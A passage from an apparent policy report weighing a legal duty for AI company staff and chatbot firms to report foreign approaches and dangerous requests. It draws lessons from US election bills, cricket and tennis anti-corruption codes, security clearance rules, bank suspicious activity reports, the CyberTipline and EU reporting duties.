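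Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, called the FIRE Act "overbroad". She said it would apply to vendors, "door knockers" and "phone bankers", according to the Election Law Blog. The Washington Times (2019) reported her objection that staff and volunteers might have to report every conversation with a foreigner. Warner replied that she had misread the bill, which he said covered only approaches from agents of foreign governments. But The Hill's *Senate GOP blocks bill to require campaigns report foreign election assistance* described it as covering foreign nationals who tried to donate or coordinate, which is a wider group. An AI duty that bound every employee would meet the same objection. One way to answer it is to list exempt requests and give worked examples, as BIS does.

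Blackburn's objection was enough to block the bill because Warner had asked for unanimous consent, which lets the Senate pass a bill without a recorded vote unless a senator objects. Warner tried again on 24 July, and another Republican objected on behalf of the majority leader, Mitch McConnell, according to Sen. Mark Warner's office (2019). Senator Cindy Hyde-Smith objected to Blumenthal's bill the same day without giving a reason, which blocked it too. The full Senate therefore never voted on whether campaigns should have to report offers they refuse.

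The House voted on a much larger package, the SHIELD Act, which also regulated online political advertising, prohibited lies about how to vote and gave the attorney general a role in correcting them. In the debate, recorded in the Congressional Record as *Stopping Harmful Interference in Elections for a Lasting Democracy Act* (2019), Representative Rodney Davis attacked those provisions as a threat to free speech and to the states' control of elections. He said both parties opposed foreign meddling and agreed on some of the bill's goals. Barry Loudermilk complained that the House had held no hearings and argued that the bill would have done nothing to stop Russia in 2016.

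Loudermilk's last point is partly right. Russian operatives did not need a campaign's cooperation to hack emails or buy Facebook advertisements, so a duty to report offers would not have revealed either. A duty to report AI approaches would similarly fail to reveal the theft of a model's weights over the internet, since the thief never has to ask an employee for help. But Russians and their intermediaries also approached the Trump campaign directly, and FBI director Christopher Wray had testified that the bureau would want to know about such offers.

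Partisanship probably hurt these proposals more than any argument about their wording. All 137 of the SHIELD Act's cosponsors were Democrats, according to ProPublica, though its supporters in the House insisted that it favoured neither party. Sen. Mark Warner had introduced his own proposal by saying that the law was necessary if the president and his son-in-law could not be trusted to report foreign contacts (Warner's office, *Senate Republicans Block Warner Attempt to Immediately Pass Legislation*, 2019). Republicans could hardly support that proposal without seeming to agree that the two men could not be trusted.

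In 2020 the Senate Intelligence Committee added the FIRE Act's requirement to an annual intelligence bill, but Senate Republicans made its removal a condition of attaching that bill to the year's defence legislation. A duty to report AI approaches could also be removed if its sponsors presented it as a defence against the sitting president. The antiboycott rules are easier to defend politically because the requesters are foreign. Cases 1 and 2 would probably attract support from both parties, but case 3 might not.

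One amendment considered in the House would have required the FBI to confirm receipt of each report and tell Congress how it was handling the reports, according to the House Rules Committee's *Stopping Harmful Interference in Elections for a Lasting Democracy (SHIELD) Act*. Such checks are less necessary under the antiboycott rules because the public can read those reports. For confidential reports about AI, a receipt would at least prevent an official from later denying that the company had reported.

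### Requests that leave no paper

The antiboycott rules work as well as they do partly because boycott requests are easy to recognise. Heinichen reports in *BIS Enforces Antiboycott Regulations for a US Company* that Quantum's customer wrote in its purchase orders that "product with COO from 'Israel' is not acceptable" (COO is country of origin). Colt, the gun maker, and Boeing got into trouble over a trade-show shipping form that already contained the boycott wording when their employees filled it in. The customers and shipping agents had no reason to hide such language, which was often a legal or commercial requirement in the countries where they did business.

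Companies can therefore search their documents for words such as "blacklist" and "Israeli origin", as Gibson Dunn advises. Investigators can do the same years later. BIS settled with Thales, a defence company, in 2026 over a form from January 2019. The duty also applies to oral requests, but the evidence in every case described here was a document.

An officer who wants a model secretly altered will avoid putting the request in writing. He may begin by asking the engineer about her work, then mention that a friend pays well for advice. If she reports him, he can say he was offering a consulting job, and if she doesn't, an inspector who searches the company's files will find no record of the approach. The requests in cases 3 and 4 could be just as vague. The company reliably has a written record only in case 2, and even there the customer can avoid words that a filter would catch.

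Some improper offers arrive in writing. The offer of Russian help to the Trump campaign in June 2016 came in an email to Donald Trump Jr., who replied "I love it". If he had had a duty to report the offer, investigators would have had a clear date from which to measure how long he failed to do so. But a law that required people to report such emails would also lead future intermediaries to make their offers by phone.

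## Do people report when they are approached? Evidence from sport and security clearances

Boycott requests usually leave a document, so the antiboycott rules are a poor guide to whether a legal duty would make the engineer in case 1 report the foreign officer who tried to bribe her. Cricket and tennis are closer to her situation because both sports punish individual players for not reporting corrupt offers they turned down. The US government imposes a similar duty on people with security clearances, who are obvious targets for foreign spies.

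### The duty in cricket

The International Cricket Council governs the international game. Article 2.4.4 of its anti-corruption code makes it an offence not to tell the council's anti-corruption unit about any approach or invitation to engage in corrupt conduct. The duty applies to players, their agents, team staff and match officials, according to a summary by ECN, a European cricket organiser. Anyone who fails to report an approach faces a ban of six months to five years, even if they refused the offer.

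A participant must report "without unnecessary delay". The code sets no number of days, but an explanatory note says that waiting until after the match in question is always too long. Tying the deadline to the harm works well in cricket because everyone knows when the match starts. An engineer would rarely know when a foreign officer planned to use an altered model, so an AI law would also need a fixed deadline.

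### Shakib Al Hasan

In November 2017 an acquaintance of Shakib Al Hasan, one of Bangladesh's best cricketers, gave Shakib's phone number to Deepak Aggarwal. Aggarwal exchanged WhatsApp messages with Shakib and asked to meet him. On 19 January 2018, Aggarwal congratulated Shakib on being named man of the match, then wrote, "do we work in this or I wait til the IPL", referring to the Indian Premier League. Shakib later confirmed that "work" meant supplying inside information. On 23 January Aggarwal asked again, "Bro anything in this series?"

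On 26 April, when Shakib had an IPL match, Aggarwal asked whether a particular player would be in the team. He then talked about bitcoin and asked for Shakib's dollar account details. Shakib replied that he wanted to meet him "first". He told investigators that he had found Aggarwal "dodgy" and had a feeling he was a bookmaker.

Shakib said he had supplied no information and taken no money, and the ICC charged him only with failing to report the three approaches. In October 2019 it banned him for two years, with the second year suspended. His captaincy and anti-corruption training counted against him, while his admissions and clean record counted in his favour. "I completely accept my sanction for not reporting the approaches," he said in a statement quoted in *Star allrounder Shakib Al Hasan banned for two years*.

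Hough (2019), in *Cricket and corruption*, asks why people who know the rules still break them. Shakib knew he had to report approaches, since he had reported one in 2008 or 2009 and admitted knowing that failing to report was itself an offence. One possible explanation is that each unreported approach made the next one harder to report. By April, a report about Aggarwal would have revealed that Shakib had already failed to report two earlier approaches, and each failure was a separate offence.

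The ICC's unit first interviewed Shakib on 23 January 2019, a year and four days after the first of the three approaches, during an investigation that included Aggarwal. By then, it was too late for a report to protect any of the matches. The investigators also relied on Shakib to explain what the messages meant, and some of the April messages had been deleted. An engineer questioned by the police about a similar exchange might decline to explain it, since the law protects people from having to incriminate themselves.

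### The duty in tennis

The International Tennis Integrity Agency (ITIA) enforces the equivalent rules in professional tennis. Under the ITIA's *Tennis Anti-Corruption Program* (2026), players, coaches, agents, family members and tournament staff must report any request to influence an event or provide inside information "as soon as possible", even if nobody mentions money. They must also report corruption they know about or suspect in others, and they may not discourage anyone from reporting. An AI law could usefully copy this last rule, because a manager worried about bad publicity might tell an engineer not to report an approach.

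The maximum penalty is a $250,000 fine and a permanent ban, but failure to report alone usually brings a much lighter penalty. The sanctioning guidelines in the ITIA's *TACP* (2025) put it in the least serious category of offence and suggest starting at a three-month suspension for a single lapse, six months for a more culpable one and three years for the worst cases. Hearing officers can depart from these figures. The starting point for a player who fixed one match alone might be only six months, so somebody who has already kept quiet about one offer has less to lose by accepting the next.

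A person who breaks the rules because they honestly and reasonably believe their own or their family's safety is under threat has a defence, but only if they promptly report what they did. The guidelines also treat a real threat as a reason for a lighter penalty, but someone too frightened to report cannot use the defence. This gap would matter in case 1, where the engineer may be afraid of the officer.

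The ITIA sanctioned 47 people for corruption in 2025, according to its *Annual Review 2025*. The review lists their names and penalties but not their offences, so readers cannot tell how many were sanctioned only for failing to report an approach. The agency also received 68 alerts about suspicious betting on matches, down from 95 in 2024. The number may be rising again. *An introduction from Karen Moorhouse, CEO of the ITIA* (Moorhouse, 2026) reports 21 alerts in the first quarter of 2026, compared with nine a year earlier, and eight more anti-corruption sanctions.

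These alerts are a poor way to detect refused offers, since a player who turns down a bribe and plays normally gives gamblers no reason to place unusual bets. Even most of the cases proven in 2025 involved behaviour that had not triggered an alert. The agency therefore depends heavily on other evidence, including information from people in tennis, but the review does not include a total for the approaches they reported.

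It does give figures for one new channel. In September 2025 the agency launched The Line, a WhatsApp service for questions and reports, after surveys of players found that difficulty of access and fear of being identified were barriers to reporting. By the end of the year it had received 54 messages, of which about 14% (seven or eight) reported a corrupt approach. Some of those people might otherwise have used an older channel, so the figure does not show how many extra reports The Line produced. Only eight of the 54 messages were anonymous, but most of the others were about topics such as medicines and supplements, which few people would be afraid to ask about under their own names.

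### Why people stay silent

Surveys can detect some of the approaches that nobody reported. *Independent Review of Integrity in Tennis* (Lewis, Wilkinson and Henzelin, 2018), commissioned in 2016 by the bodies that run professional tennis, describes an anonymous survey answered by more than 3,200 players. Of these, 14.5% said they had first-hand knowledge of match-fixing. Among players with first-hand knowledge of some kind of corruption, 35.1% said that players "never" or "rarely" reported it, and only 5.6% said that players did so "most of the time" or "always".

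Tennis had adopted its uniform anti-corruption rules seven years before the review began, and more than 25,000 players had completed the training by the time it ended, so the survey suggests that a duty and a training course may not be enough. But the players were describing what others did, and some may have been guessing. The survey was also voluntary, and Lewis and colleagues warn that those who answered may not have been typical. It also cannot show whether even fewer players would have reported approaches without a duty.

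In a European survey of more than 5,000 athletes, coaches, referees and others in seven countries, nearly 20% had encountered a direct or indirect proposal to fix a match, according to IRIS's *Nearly 20% of people in sports confronted with (in)direct match-fixing proposals* (2021). Of those, 48% had never told anyone, according to EPOSM (2021), the project behind the survey. Most of the others had told a teammate, a coach or a board member of their club. Very few had used an anonymous hotline or gone to the police.

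This is more encouraging than it looks, because about half of these people did tell somebody. An engineer might mention the officer's approach to a colleague or her manager long before she considered calling the FBI. If the law also required the company to pass on what it learned, her remark could lead to a report. The company would need to train managers to recognise an approach when they heard about one. In case 4, the person she told might be working for the requester.

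Research on doping gives a fuller account of people's reasons, although it concerns athletes who noticed someone else's wrongdoing rather than athletes who received an offer. *Behaviours and Beliefs Related to Whistleblowing Against Doping in Sport* sorted the explanations of 116 athletes who had identified doping and decided not to report it:

| Reason for not reporting doping | Share of the 116 athletes |
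|---|---|
| It was not their problem | 37% |
| Fear of the consequences | 27% |
| A "code of silence" in the team | 17% |
| Lack of knowledge or trust | 10% |

A legal duty directly addresses the most common reason for not reporting, because it makes the matter the witness's responsibility. It does much less to reduce fear. *Qualitative analysis of the factors associated with whistleblowing intentions among athletes* drew on interviews in six European countries. One athlete, Paul, worried about being "ostracised" by people he had trained with for years. Another, Luke, thought that accusing a club's best athlete could harm the accuser, and that the club might not pass the information on.

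Loyalty should matter less in case 1 than in sport, because the engineer owes a foreign intelligence officer nothing. It could still discourage her from reporting if a colleague had introduced them, as an acquaintance passed on Shakib's number, because reporting the officer would then mean naming the colleague. Fear could matter more than in sport, because an intelligence service can threaten relatives who live in its country, and her employer's promise of confidentiality would not protect them.

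### What cleared people and companies must report

In 2016 the US Director of National Intelligence issued Security Executive Agent Directive 3, which puts a reporting duty on individuals who have access to classified information or hold sensitive government positions. They must report unofficial contact with a known or suspected foreign intelligence service, and continuing relationships with foreign nationals that involve affection or personal obligation. They must also report attempts to coax or blackmail them into giving up classified information, whether or not they agreed to anything. Contractors' employees normally report to their company's security officer.

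Under section 117.8 of title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations, the company itself must report attempts by anyone, of any nationality, to gain unauthorised access to classified information or to compromise a cleared employee. It must also report contacts suggesting that a foreign intelligence service is targeting a cleared employee. These "suspicious contact reports" go to the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which oversees security at most firms that do classified work. If the company learns of possible espionage or sabotage at any of its locations, it must also promptly report it to the FBI in writing.

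| Who has the duty | What they must report | Deadline | Recipient | Possible penalty for silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in international cricket | Approaches to engage in corrupt conduct | Without unnecessary delay, and never after the match | ICC's anti-corruption unit | Ban of six months to five years |
| People in professional tennis | Requests to influence an event or provide inside information | As soon as possible | ITIA | Fine of up to $250,000 and a permanent ban |
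| People with clearances | Contact with suspected foreign intelligence services, among other things | As soon as possible | Security officer or government agency | Loss of clearance |
| Companies with clearances | Suspicious contacts, and possible espionage or sabotage | Promptly for espionage or sabotage | DCSA, and in some cases the FBI | Loss of the company's clearance |

Tennis players have to judge what a person who approaches them wants, while people with security clearances often have to judge who that person is. A spy can get around either rule. If he introduces himself as a consultant, a cleared engineer may not suspect that he works for a government. If he only asks about her job, a rule modelled on tennis would not apply until he requested something improper. An AI law that required a report when either test was met would be harder to avoid.

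The clearance system also gives people credit for reporting promptly, whereas a player in sport who reports an offer mainly avoids punishment. Under the guidelines for deciding whether somebody's foreign ties make them a security risk, officials count prompt reporting of foreign contacts and requests in the person's favour. They count a failure to report a contact against the person if reporting it was required.

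### What the government receives

DCSA received nearly 24,000 suspicious contact reports in fiscal year 2021, according to HSToday. More recently, it received over 32,000 in one year and considered 3,000 to 4,000 of them serious, according to DVIDS, the US military's media service. In Air University's *Agency protects DOD classified work from adversaries*, a DCSA official estimated that the agency narrows 30,000 contacts a year to 4,000 or 5,000 credible reports of enemy activity. By these estimates, the agency judges roughly one report in ten, or a little more, to be serious or credible.

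The agency uses these reports to work out which technologies, companies and people foreign governments are targeting. It publishes the results in an annual threat report, which also informs the wider intelligence community, and works with the FBI on arrests. It also warns companies about the methods it sees. In one breakdown of these methods, DCSA attributed 21% to the "exploitation of experts", including paid consultations, and 16% to the exploitation of business relationships. It urged companies to retrain their staff and encourage them to report such contacts. An engineer who has read a warning about paid consultations is more likely to recognise such an offer.

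These numbers show that a duty can produce a steady supply of reports about foreign approaches, including many that came to nothing. They are weaker evidence that people report approaches made in private conversation. A suspicious contact can be an unsolicited email asking about a restricted product, and a security officer needs no courage to forward one. The published totals do not separate such emails from offers made over dinner. The agency oversees roughly 12,500 contractor facilities, so the average is between two and three reports per facility each year, and a few large companies may send most of them.

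The rise from 24,000 to 32,000 also does not show that people became more willing to report. Foreign governments may have made more approaches, or companies may have started reporting emails that they used to delete. The agency cannot easily check what companies leave out. GAO found in April 2026 that the agency carries out less than 40% of its required inspections of contractor facilities, and that its computer system lacks the analytic tools to identify risks and regional trends easily. GAO was assessing the agency's oversight of facilities as a whole, but weak analysis would also make it harder to connect one suspicious contact with another.

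### Measuring silence

Investigators can sometimes estimate how many approaches go unreported if they start with the requester. Suppose the FBI arrests a foreign intelligence officer and finds a list of 20 engineers he approached. If eight had reported him, the reporting rate for that officer was 40%. While investigating Aggarwal, the ICC found that he had approached Shakib three times and that Shakib had reported none of the approaches.

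The method is biased because investigators are more likely to catch an officer whom several engineers have reported. The lists they find may therefore overstate how often people report approaches. An inquiry that began with an intercepted message or a defector would give a fairer estimate. Governments would probably keep the results secret, but they could still use them to judge whether a duty to report was working.

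A company could send its staff fake approaches, as many already do with phishing emails, and count how many they report. This would show whether training had improved reporting. It could also backfire if employees resented the tests or mistook a real spy's approach for another test.

### The engineer in case 1

Most people who work at AI companies hold no security clearance and have signed nothing like the cricket or tennis code. Some AI companies do classified work, and their cleared employees have the same reporting duties as anyone else with a clearance. But the engineer best placed to alter a commercial model may work alongside a cleared colleague and have no duty to report. If she told her employer about the officer and it had a facility clearance, the company might have to tell the FBI about possible sabotage. If she told nobody, neither she nor the company would have broken those rules.

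Companies could fill part of this gap by adding a duty to report approaches to their employment contracts. Sport works similarly, since players accept the rules when they enter a competition. However, the ICC can ban a player from all organised cricket, and losing a clearance bars a person from classified work at every employer. An AI company can only dismiss an engineer who fails to report, and a competitor might hire her the following week without knowing why she left. A statute could impose the same penalty wherever she worked.

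Lawmakers should be careful about how much of the clearance rules they copy. Many AI researchers were born abroad and have close friends and relatives there. A duty to report every lasting relationship with a foreign national would intrude on their private lives and produce so many reports that the few important ones would be hard to find. It would also make them look like suspects, which would discourage them from trusting the security team. A duty to report only improper requests and contact with suspected intelligence officers would avoid most of these problems.

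A legal duty would probably persuade some people to report approaches that they would otherwise consider none of their business. Evidence from tennis suggests that many others would stay silent unless they knew whom to tell and trusted that person to keep their names confidential. The large number of suspicious contact reports is consistent with this, because cleared employees have a security officer whose job includes receiving such reports. But the government introduced training, security officers and penalties as parts of one system, and nobody has separated their effects.

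A duty could even help the foreign officer if the penalty for a late report were severe. Suppose the engineer refuses his first offer but tells nobody, perhaps because she is embarrassed to have accepted the dinner. At their next meeting, he can point out that she has already broken the law and could lose her job if anyone found out. Lawmakers could weaken this threat by letting her report late without punishment if she did so before investigators contacted her.

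## Would reports swamp those who receive them? Evidence from banks, online platforms and chemical sales

A severe penalty for silence would also affect people who have nothing worth reporting. If an engineer could lose her career for ignoring an approach, she might report every stranger who asked odd questions about her job. A chatbot company in the same position might report thousands of customers. Robert Diab expects AI companies to engage in this *defensive reporting*, which means sending reports of little value to avoid being punished for silence. Banks, online platforms and chemical sellers already have to report suspicions, and their experience helps show when defensive reporting happens.

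### What a bank must report

An American bank must file a suspicious activity report (SAR) if it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that a transaction of $5,000 or more involves the proceeds of crime, evades reporting rules or has no apparent lawful purpose. It has 30 days to file from when it detects the relevant facts, or 60 if it cannot identify a suspect. In urgent cases, such as ongoing money laundering, it must also telephone law enforcement immediately. The report goes to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury Department, and the bank may not tell the customer about it.

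The duty covers attempted transactions as well as completed ones, so a bank may still have to report someone whose cash it refused to take, much as an AI company would have to report a request it had refused. The $5,000 minimum does not apply when a national bank suspects one of its own directors or employees of a crime. An AI law could similarly drop its threshold of expected harm for requests from insiders. That would help in case 4, because nobody can quantify the damage that a chief executive's hidden loyalty might do.

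Banks must also report every cash transaction above $10,000, but launderers get around this rule by splitting their money into smaller deposits. The United States added the suspicious activity report (SAR) in 1996, according to *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2006), an economic study of bank reporting. Regulators deliberately left "suspicious" vague so that criminals could not learn exactly what to avoid. Lawmakers would face the same choice between a precise rule and a vague one with AI. Companies could easily follow a rule to report any question that named a listed pathogen, but requesters could easily avoid it by leaving out the name. A vague rule is harder to evade, but companies can never be sure that they have reported enough.

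### How many reports investigators use

Banks and other financial businesses filed 4.8 million SARs in fiscal year 2025, up from 4.3 million three years earlier, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). That is about 13,000 a day. The ten institutions that filed the most accounted for about 45% of the previous year's total, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for FY 2024*.

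It is much harder to find out how many of these reports anyone uses. In 2018 the Bank Policy Institute, a trade group for large banks, published a survey of 19 institutions, which had reviewed about 16 million alerts from their monitoring software and filed some 640,000 SARs in 2017. Among the institutions that kept track, a median of 4% of SARs led to a follow-up inquiry from law enforcement. The group wants lighter rules for its members, and its measure leaves out reports that investigators read without contacting the bank.

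Government figures give a similar impression if one counts reports, but a better one if one counts investigations. In fiscal year 2025, the FBI linked about 20,000 SARs to people it was investigating in five programmes, including terrorism, drugs and public corruption. That is around 0.4% of the SARs filed that year, though the FBI is only one of 464 agencies that can search the database. At the criminal investigation arm of the Internal Revenue Service, about 71% of new cases had at least one SAR on file about the main subject, but only about 10% had started with a SAR.

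SARs therefore seem to work better as a searchable archive than as a way to prompt quick action. An investigator who already suspects somebody can search millions of reports for that person's name in seconds, and irrelevant reports barely slow the search. A similar archive of AI approaches would help investigators connect refused requests. It would be much less useful when somebody needed to read a single request for help with a pathogen the week it arrived.

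About 1,400 users of FinCEN's database answered a satisfaction survey in 2025, and 86% said the data had helped them open a new investigation or examination. FinCEN warns that a low response rate may make the survey less reliable, and people who find the reports useful may have been more willing to answer. Judge and Kashyap (2024) describe the whole system as expansive and expensive, and say public and academic debate about it is extremely limited.

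### Why a bigger fine can produce worse information

Takáts models a government that fines banks only for failing to report money laundering. In his model, a bank pays to check a transaction and gets an imperfect indication of whether the transaction is laundering. The bank cannot pass on everything it knows, so investigators see only whether it filed a report, and they use the reports to decide where to look hardest. If they discover laundering that the bank did not report, the government fines the bank. If the bank reports an honest customer, it pays only for the paperwork.

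A bank that checks a transaction and finds nothing wrong still cannot be certain that it is innocent. Let *q* be the remaining chance that the transaction is laundering, *d* the chance that investigators discover laundering that nobody reported, *F* the fine and *c* the cost of filing a report. Not reporting the transaction costs the bank *q* × *d* × *F* on average. If the fine exceeds *c* ÷ (*q* × *d*), this is more than the cost of filing, so the bank will report every transaction, even those that look innocent.

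Some invented figures show how this works. Suppose 1% of transactions are laundering, a check costs $10, and checks give the right answer nine times in ten. About 8% of the transactions that fail the check will be laundering, compared with about 0.1% of those that pass. A report costs $100 to file, and investigators discover 1% of the laundering that nobody reports. If these figures stay fixed, the bank's cheapest choice depends on the fine:

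| Fine for silence (invented figures) | What the bank does | Chance that a reported transaction is laundering |
|---|---|---|
| Below about $230,000 | Checks nothing and reports nothing | No reports |
| About $230,000 to $8.9 million | Reports only transactions that fail the check | About 8% |
| Above about $8.9 million | Reports every transaction | 1%, the same as for a transaction chosen at random |

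With a fine of $10 million, not reporting an innocent-looking transaction costs the bank $112 on average, so it spends $100 on a report instead. Takáts calls this "crying wolf". Reports on everything are as uninformative as no reports at all, and in his model they lead to no more prosecutions, but they cost money to write. The best fine is therefore large enough to make the bank check its customers but small enough that it doesn't report most of them.

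He also concludes that the fine for silence should be lower when laundering does more harm. The government will investigate a more harmful crime harder, so a bank that stays silent is more likely to be caught and a smaller fine has the same effect. Lawmakers writing an AI duty would probably want to do the opposite and set their heaviest fines for silence about weapons of mass destruction.

Whether heavy fines would cause a flood of reports about AI depends largely on how often investigators would discover a failure to report. The engineer in case 1 may be the only witness and is unlikely to be found out, so even a large fine might not make her report harmless strangers. But if the customer in case 2 later carried out an attack, police could search the records of every chatbot he had used and find every question they had refused to answer. A company that expected this would have good reason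 to report every question about pathogens.

Easy paperwork makes the problem worse. FinCEN once estimated that a SAR took a compliance officer between half an hour and three hours. An AI company could write software that flagged a conversation, completed the form and sent it within seconds. If a report cost almost nothing, even a small fine could persuade the company to report everything. Takáts would charge banks a fee for each report and, if necessary, return the money to the industry as a whole. He also suggests a period without fines for banks that have reported well. A fee might suit a chatbot company with millions of flagged conversations, but it would be a bad idea to charge a frightened engineer who has one approach to report.

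The American evidence up to 2004 fits the model. FinCEN's fines for failing to file SARs grew from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004, and the number of reports rose steeply. Prosecutions for money laundering peaked in 1999 and then declined, although estimates of the amount laundered hardly changed. In 2005, FinCEN complained that institutions were filing reports "regardless of whether the conduct or transaction identified is suspicious". False reports can also harm innocent people. Takáts mentions one about Bob Dole, a former Senate majority leader and presidential candidate.

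This evidence is suggestive at best. Prosecutors had other priorities after the attacks of September 2001, which could also explain the fall in laundering cases. Fines and reports have both grown since then. FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion in penalties in fiscal year 2025, most of it on TD Bank, and annual SARs have risen about sevenfold since 2004. But more kinds of business now have to file SARs, so fines cannot explain all of the increase.

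Italian data suggest otherwise. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared reports from Italian banks before and after inspections. Banks sent more reports after an inspection, especially if the authority took further action, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. One possible reason is that inspectors can examine how a bank reaches its decisions, whereas the government in Takáts's model can only punish the bank for missing a launderer. An AI law could likewise penalize companies that had no sensible process for handling approaches, rather than every company that misjudged one.

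### The child-abuse tipline

Under section 2258A of title 18 of the US Code, an online provider that has actual knowledge of apparent child sexual abuse material must report it to the CyberTipline. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit, runs the tipline and passes reports to the police. As Van Dort explains, the provider has no duty to search for the material or monitor its users. It can be fined up to $850,000 for failing to report material it knows about, or $600,000 if it has fewer than 100 million monthly users.

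A duty to report can produce many reports even if it doesn't require companies to search. The tipline received 21.3 million reports in 2025, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, and all but about 170,000 came from companies. Many companies choose to search, which is easy because software can compare each uploaded file with a list of digital fingerprints of known abuse images. Just over 300 companies sent reports that year, and five of them sent more than three-quarters of the total. The number of reports therefore depends heavily on how much a few companies search.

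About 53,000 reports, or one in 400, were urgent or involved a child in imminent danger. NCMEC classed more than 4.5 million as "informational", meaning that they contained too little for the police to act on or concerned images already reported many times. More than a tenth of the companies' reports lacked the information needed to work out where the offence had happened. Amazon's AI division alone sent over 1.1 million reports about suspected material in AI training data, and none contained anything that would help the police find an offender or a victim.

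Even complete reports can be hard to rank. Pfefferkorn's *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* draws on interviews with 66 people, including police officers, prosecutors, defence lawyers and staff at NCMEC and online platforms. Two reports can look almost identical to a police officer even when investigating one would produce nothing useful and investigating the other would reveal a person who is abusing a child. Officers who cannot investigate both have to guess. The study attributes the difficulty to incomplete reports, NCMEC's difficulty in updating its technology quickly, and legal limits on what NCMEC and the police may do. Even so, interviewees across the system said the reports could be enormously valuable.

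Some of these faults can be fixed. NCMEC named 12 companies whose reports mostly failed to show where the offence took place, and early in 2026 it saw significant improvements from three of them, including Amazon's AI division and xAI. An authority that received reports of approaches seeking AI-enabled harm could return useless ones to the sender. A careless company would lose some time but would not be punished for reporting.

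The tipline also shows how reports can increase when lawmakers widen a duty to report. The REPORT Act of 2024 required providers, which already had to report abuse images, to report child sex trafficking and the online enticement of children too. Platforms sent 8,480 reports of trafficking in 2023. In 2025, the first full year under the new law, they sent 105,877, about twelve times as many, according to NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026). NCMEC believes the new figure is closer to the true scale of the crime. That may be right, but some of the increase could also be defensive reporting, and the totals don't show how much.

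AI companies already use the tipline to report some of their customers' requests. In 2025 NCMEC received more than 30,000 reports of users who tried to generate abuse material by uploading images and typing instructions. This is the closest thing to a published count of requests like the one in case 2. Unlike most requests for abuse images, though, a question about a virus seldom makes the user's purpose clear. There is also no list of dangerous intentions for software to check against, as there is for known abuse images.

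### Threats to life under EU law

Article 18 of the EU's Digital Services Act does require companies to judge intentions. A company that stores content for its users (a "hosting service") must promptly tell the police or judicial authorities if it learns of anything that makes it suspect that a crime threatening someone's life or safety has happened or is "likely to take place". The largest platforms have had this duty since August 2023 and all other hosting services since February 2024, according to *Notification obligation pursuant to Article 18 of the Digital Services Act*, by Germany's federal criminal police (BKA). It is less clear whether a chatbot company that stores customers' conversations counts as a hosting service.

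Despite the duty's breadth, Germany received only 1,789 notices between October 2023 and December 2024, according to the Bundesregierung's *Bericht über die Art und Anzahl der dem Bundeskriminalamt gemeldeten Straftaten*, a government report to parliament. Three German companies sent 87% of them: the chat services Knuddels and Deutscher Chat, and the web host Hetzner. The largest platforms and search engines together sent 95. In 2024, the Federal Criminal Police Office (BKA) considered 71% of the notices relevant to the police, including some about suicide, which is not a crime in Germany. It could identify the responsible local force in only 64% of cases.

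Most of the notices concerned sexual offences, and only a handful concerned offences against life. The German government thinks the largest platforms may not be complying properly, and suggests the law's vagueness about which crimes count may be one reason. Notices can also go to other authorities, so the German total is incomplete. The European Commission was still consulting on which offences fall under Article 18 more than two years after the largest platforms had to start complying, according to its *Factual Summary Report on the targeted consultation* (2026).

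The same large platforms report far more under American law. In 2024 the BKA received about 127,000 reports from them through NCMEC, compared with 82 sent directly under Article 18. This is partly because reports of child abuse normally go through NCMEC anyway, but the American duty also specifies much more precisely what companies must report and where to send it. The German figures suggest that a vague duty can produce too few reports as well as too many. A possible explanation, based on Takáts's model, is that a company that does not expect a fine has little reason to report.

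### Buyers of explosives ingredients and DNA

The European Union has a narrower duty for sellers of chemicals that can be used to make bombs. Under Article 9 of Regulation 2019/1148, shops, wholesalers and online marketplaces must report a suspicious transaction within 24 hours of deciding that it is suspicious. They must also report attempted transactions, even if they refused the sale. The article treats it as a warning sign if a customer cannot explain what the chemical is for, wants an unusual quantity, refuses to prove their identity or insists on an unusual way of paying.

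This rule helps to limit the number of reports by covering only listed chemicals, such as acetone and concentrated hydrogen peroxide, and by letting sellers consider whether the buyer has an obvious use for them, as a decorator does for acetone. Each country has a contact point for reports, usually in the police, and some answer the telephone at any hour. The European Commission's *Legislation on chemicals used in Home Made Explosives* (2025) gives contact details for these offices but no totals for the reports they receive, so it is hard to judge how well the limits work.

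An AI company could use similar warning signs in case 2. It could ask the customer why he wanted to know about the pathogen and where he worked, then report him only if his answers made no sense or he refused to give any. This would take more effort than flagging the word "anthrax", but the police would receive fewer reports about students' questions. However, a shopkeeper can see the customer, while an AI company would have to rely on his answers, and a determined customer could make up a convincing story about working in a laboratory.

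Companies that make synthetic DNA to order already ask such questions. In October 2023 the US Department of Health and Human Services issued voluntary guidance advising them to compare each order with the genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens and toxins. If an order matches, the company should check whether the customer has a legitimate reason for it, and contact the FBI if serious doubts remain. Most researchers who order part of a dangerous virus can explain why, so a match need not lead to a report.

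This system depends on companies noticing the order. In 2024 Kevin Esvelt's laboratory at MIT reported that it had ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers and that 36 had sent them. If a rule requires reports only after a careful check, any order that the check misses will go unreported. A customer who divides an order among several companies may also go unreported.

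### One planner in a million

Scanning chatbot users for people planning mass murder is difficult because there are so few of them. Suppose a company has a billion users, of whom 1,000 are planning an attack. Its software catches all 1,000 but also wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else, which is about a million people. Only about one flagged user in 1,000 would be planning an attack. If an analyst spent ten minutes on each flagged user, reviewing them all would keep about 100 people busy for a year.

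These figures are invented and optimistic. No real system would catch every planner, and the error rate here is per user per year. If the software instead wrongly flagged 0.1% of messages, and each user sent 1,000 messages a year, there would be about a billion false alarms.

Human review could considerably reduce the number of reports. Suppose reviewers dismissed 99% of the false alarms but also 20% of the real ones. About 10,000 false reports and 800 true ones would remain, so roughly one in 14 would be real. OpenAI's figure of a little over 200 referrals in three months suggests that companies already filter heavily when the decision is theirs. A large fine for each missed planner would discourage reviewers from dismissing anything, and the police could still end up with the million alarms.

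A duty to report approaches made to staff would involve far fewer people. Suppose the companies it covers employ 20,000 people, and one in 100 receives a real approach each year. Suppose also that 60% of those people report it, and that one in 100 of the remaining employees reports something innocent by mistake.

| Invented figures for one year | Software scans chatbot users | Staff report approaches made to them |
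|---|---|---|
| People covered | 1 billion | 20,000 |
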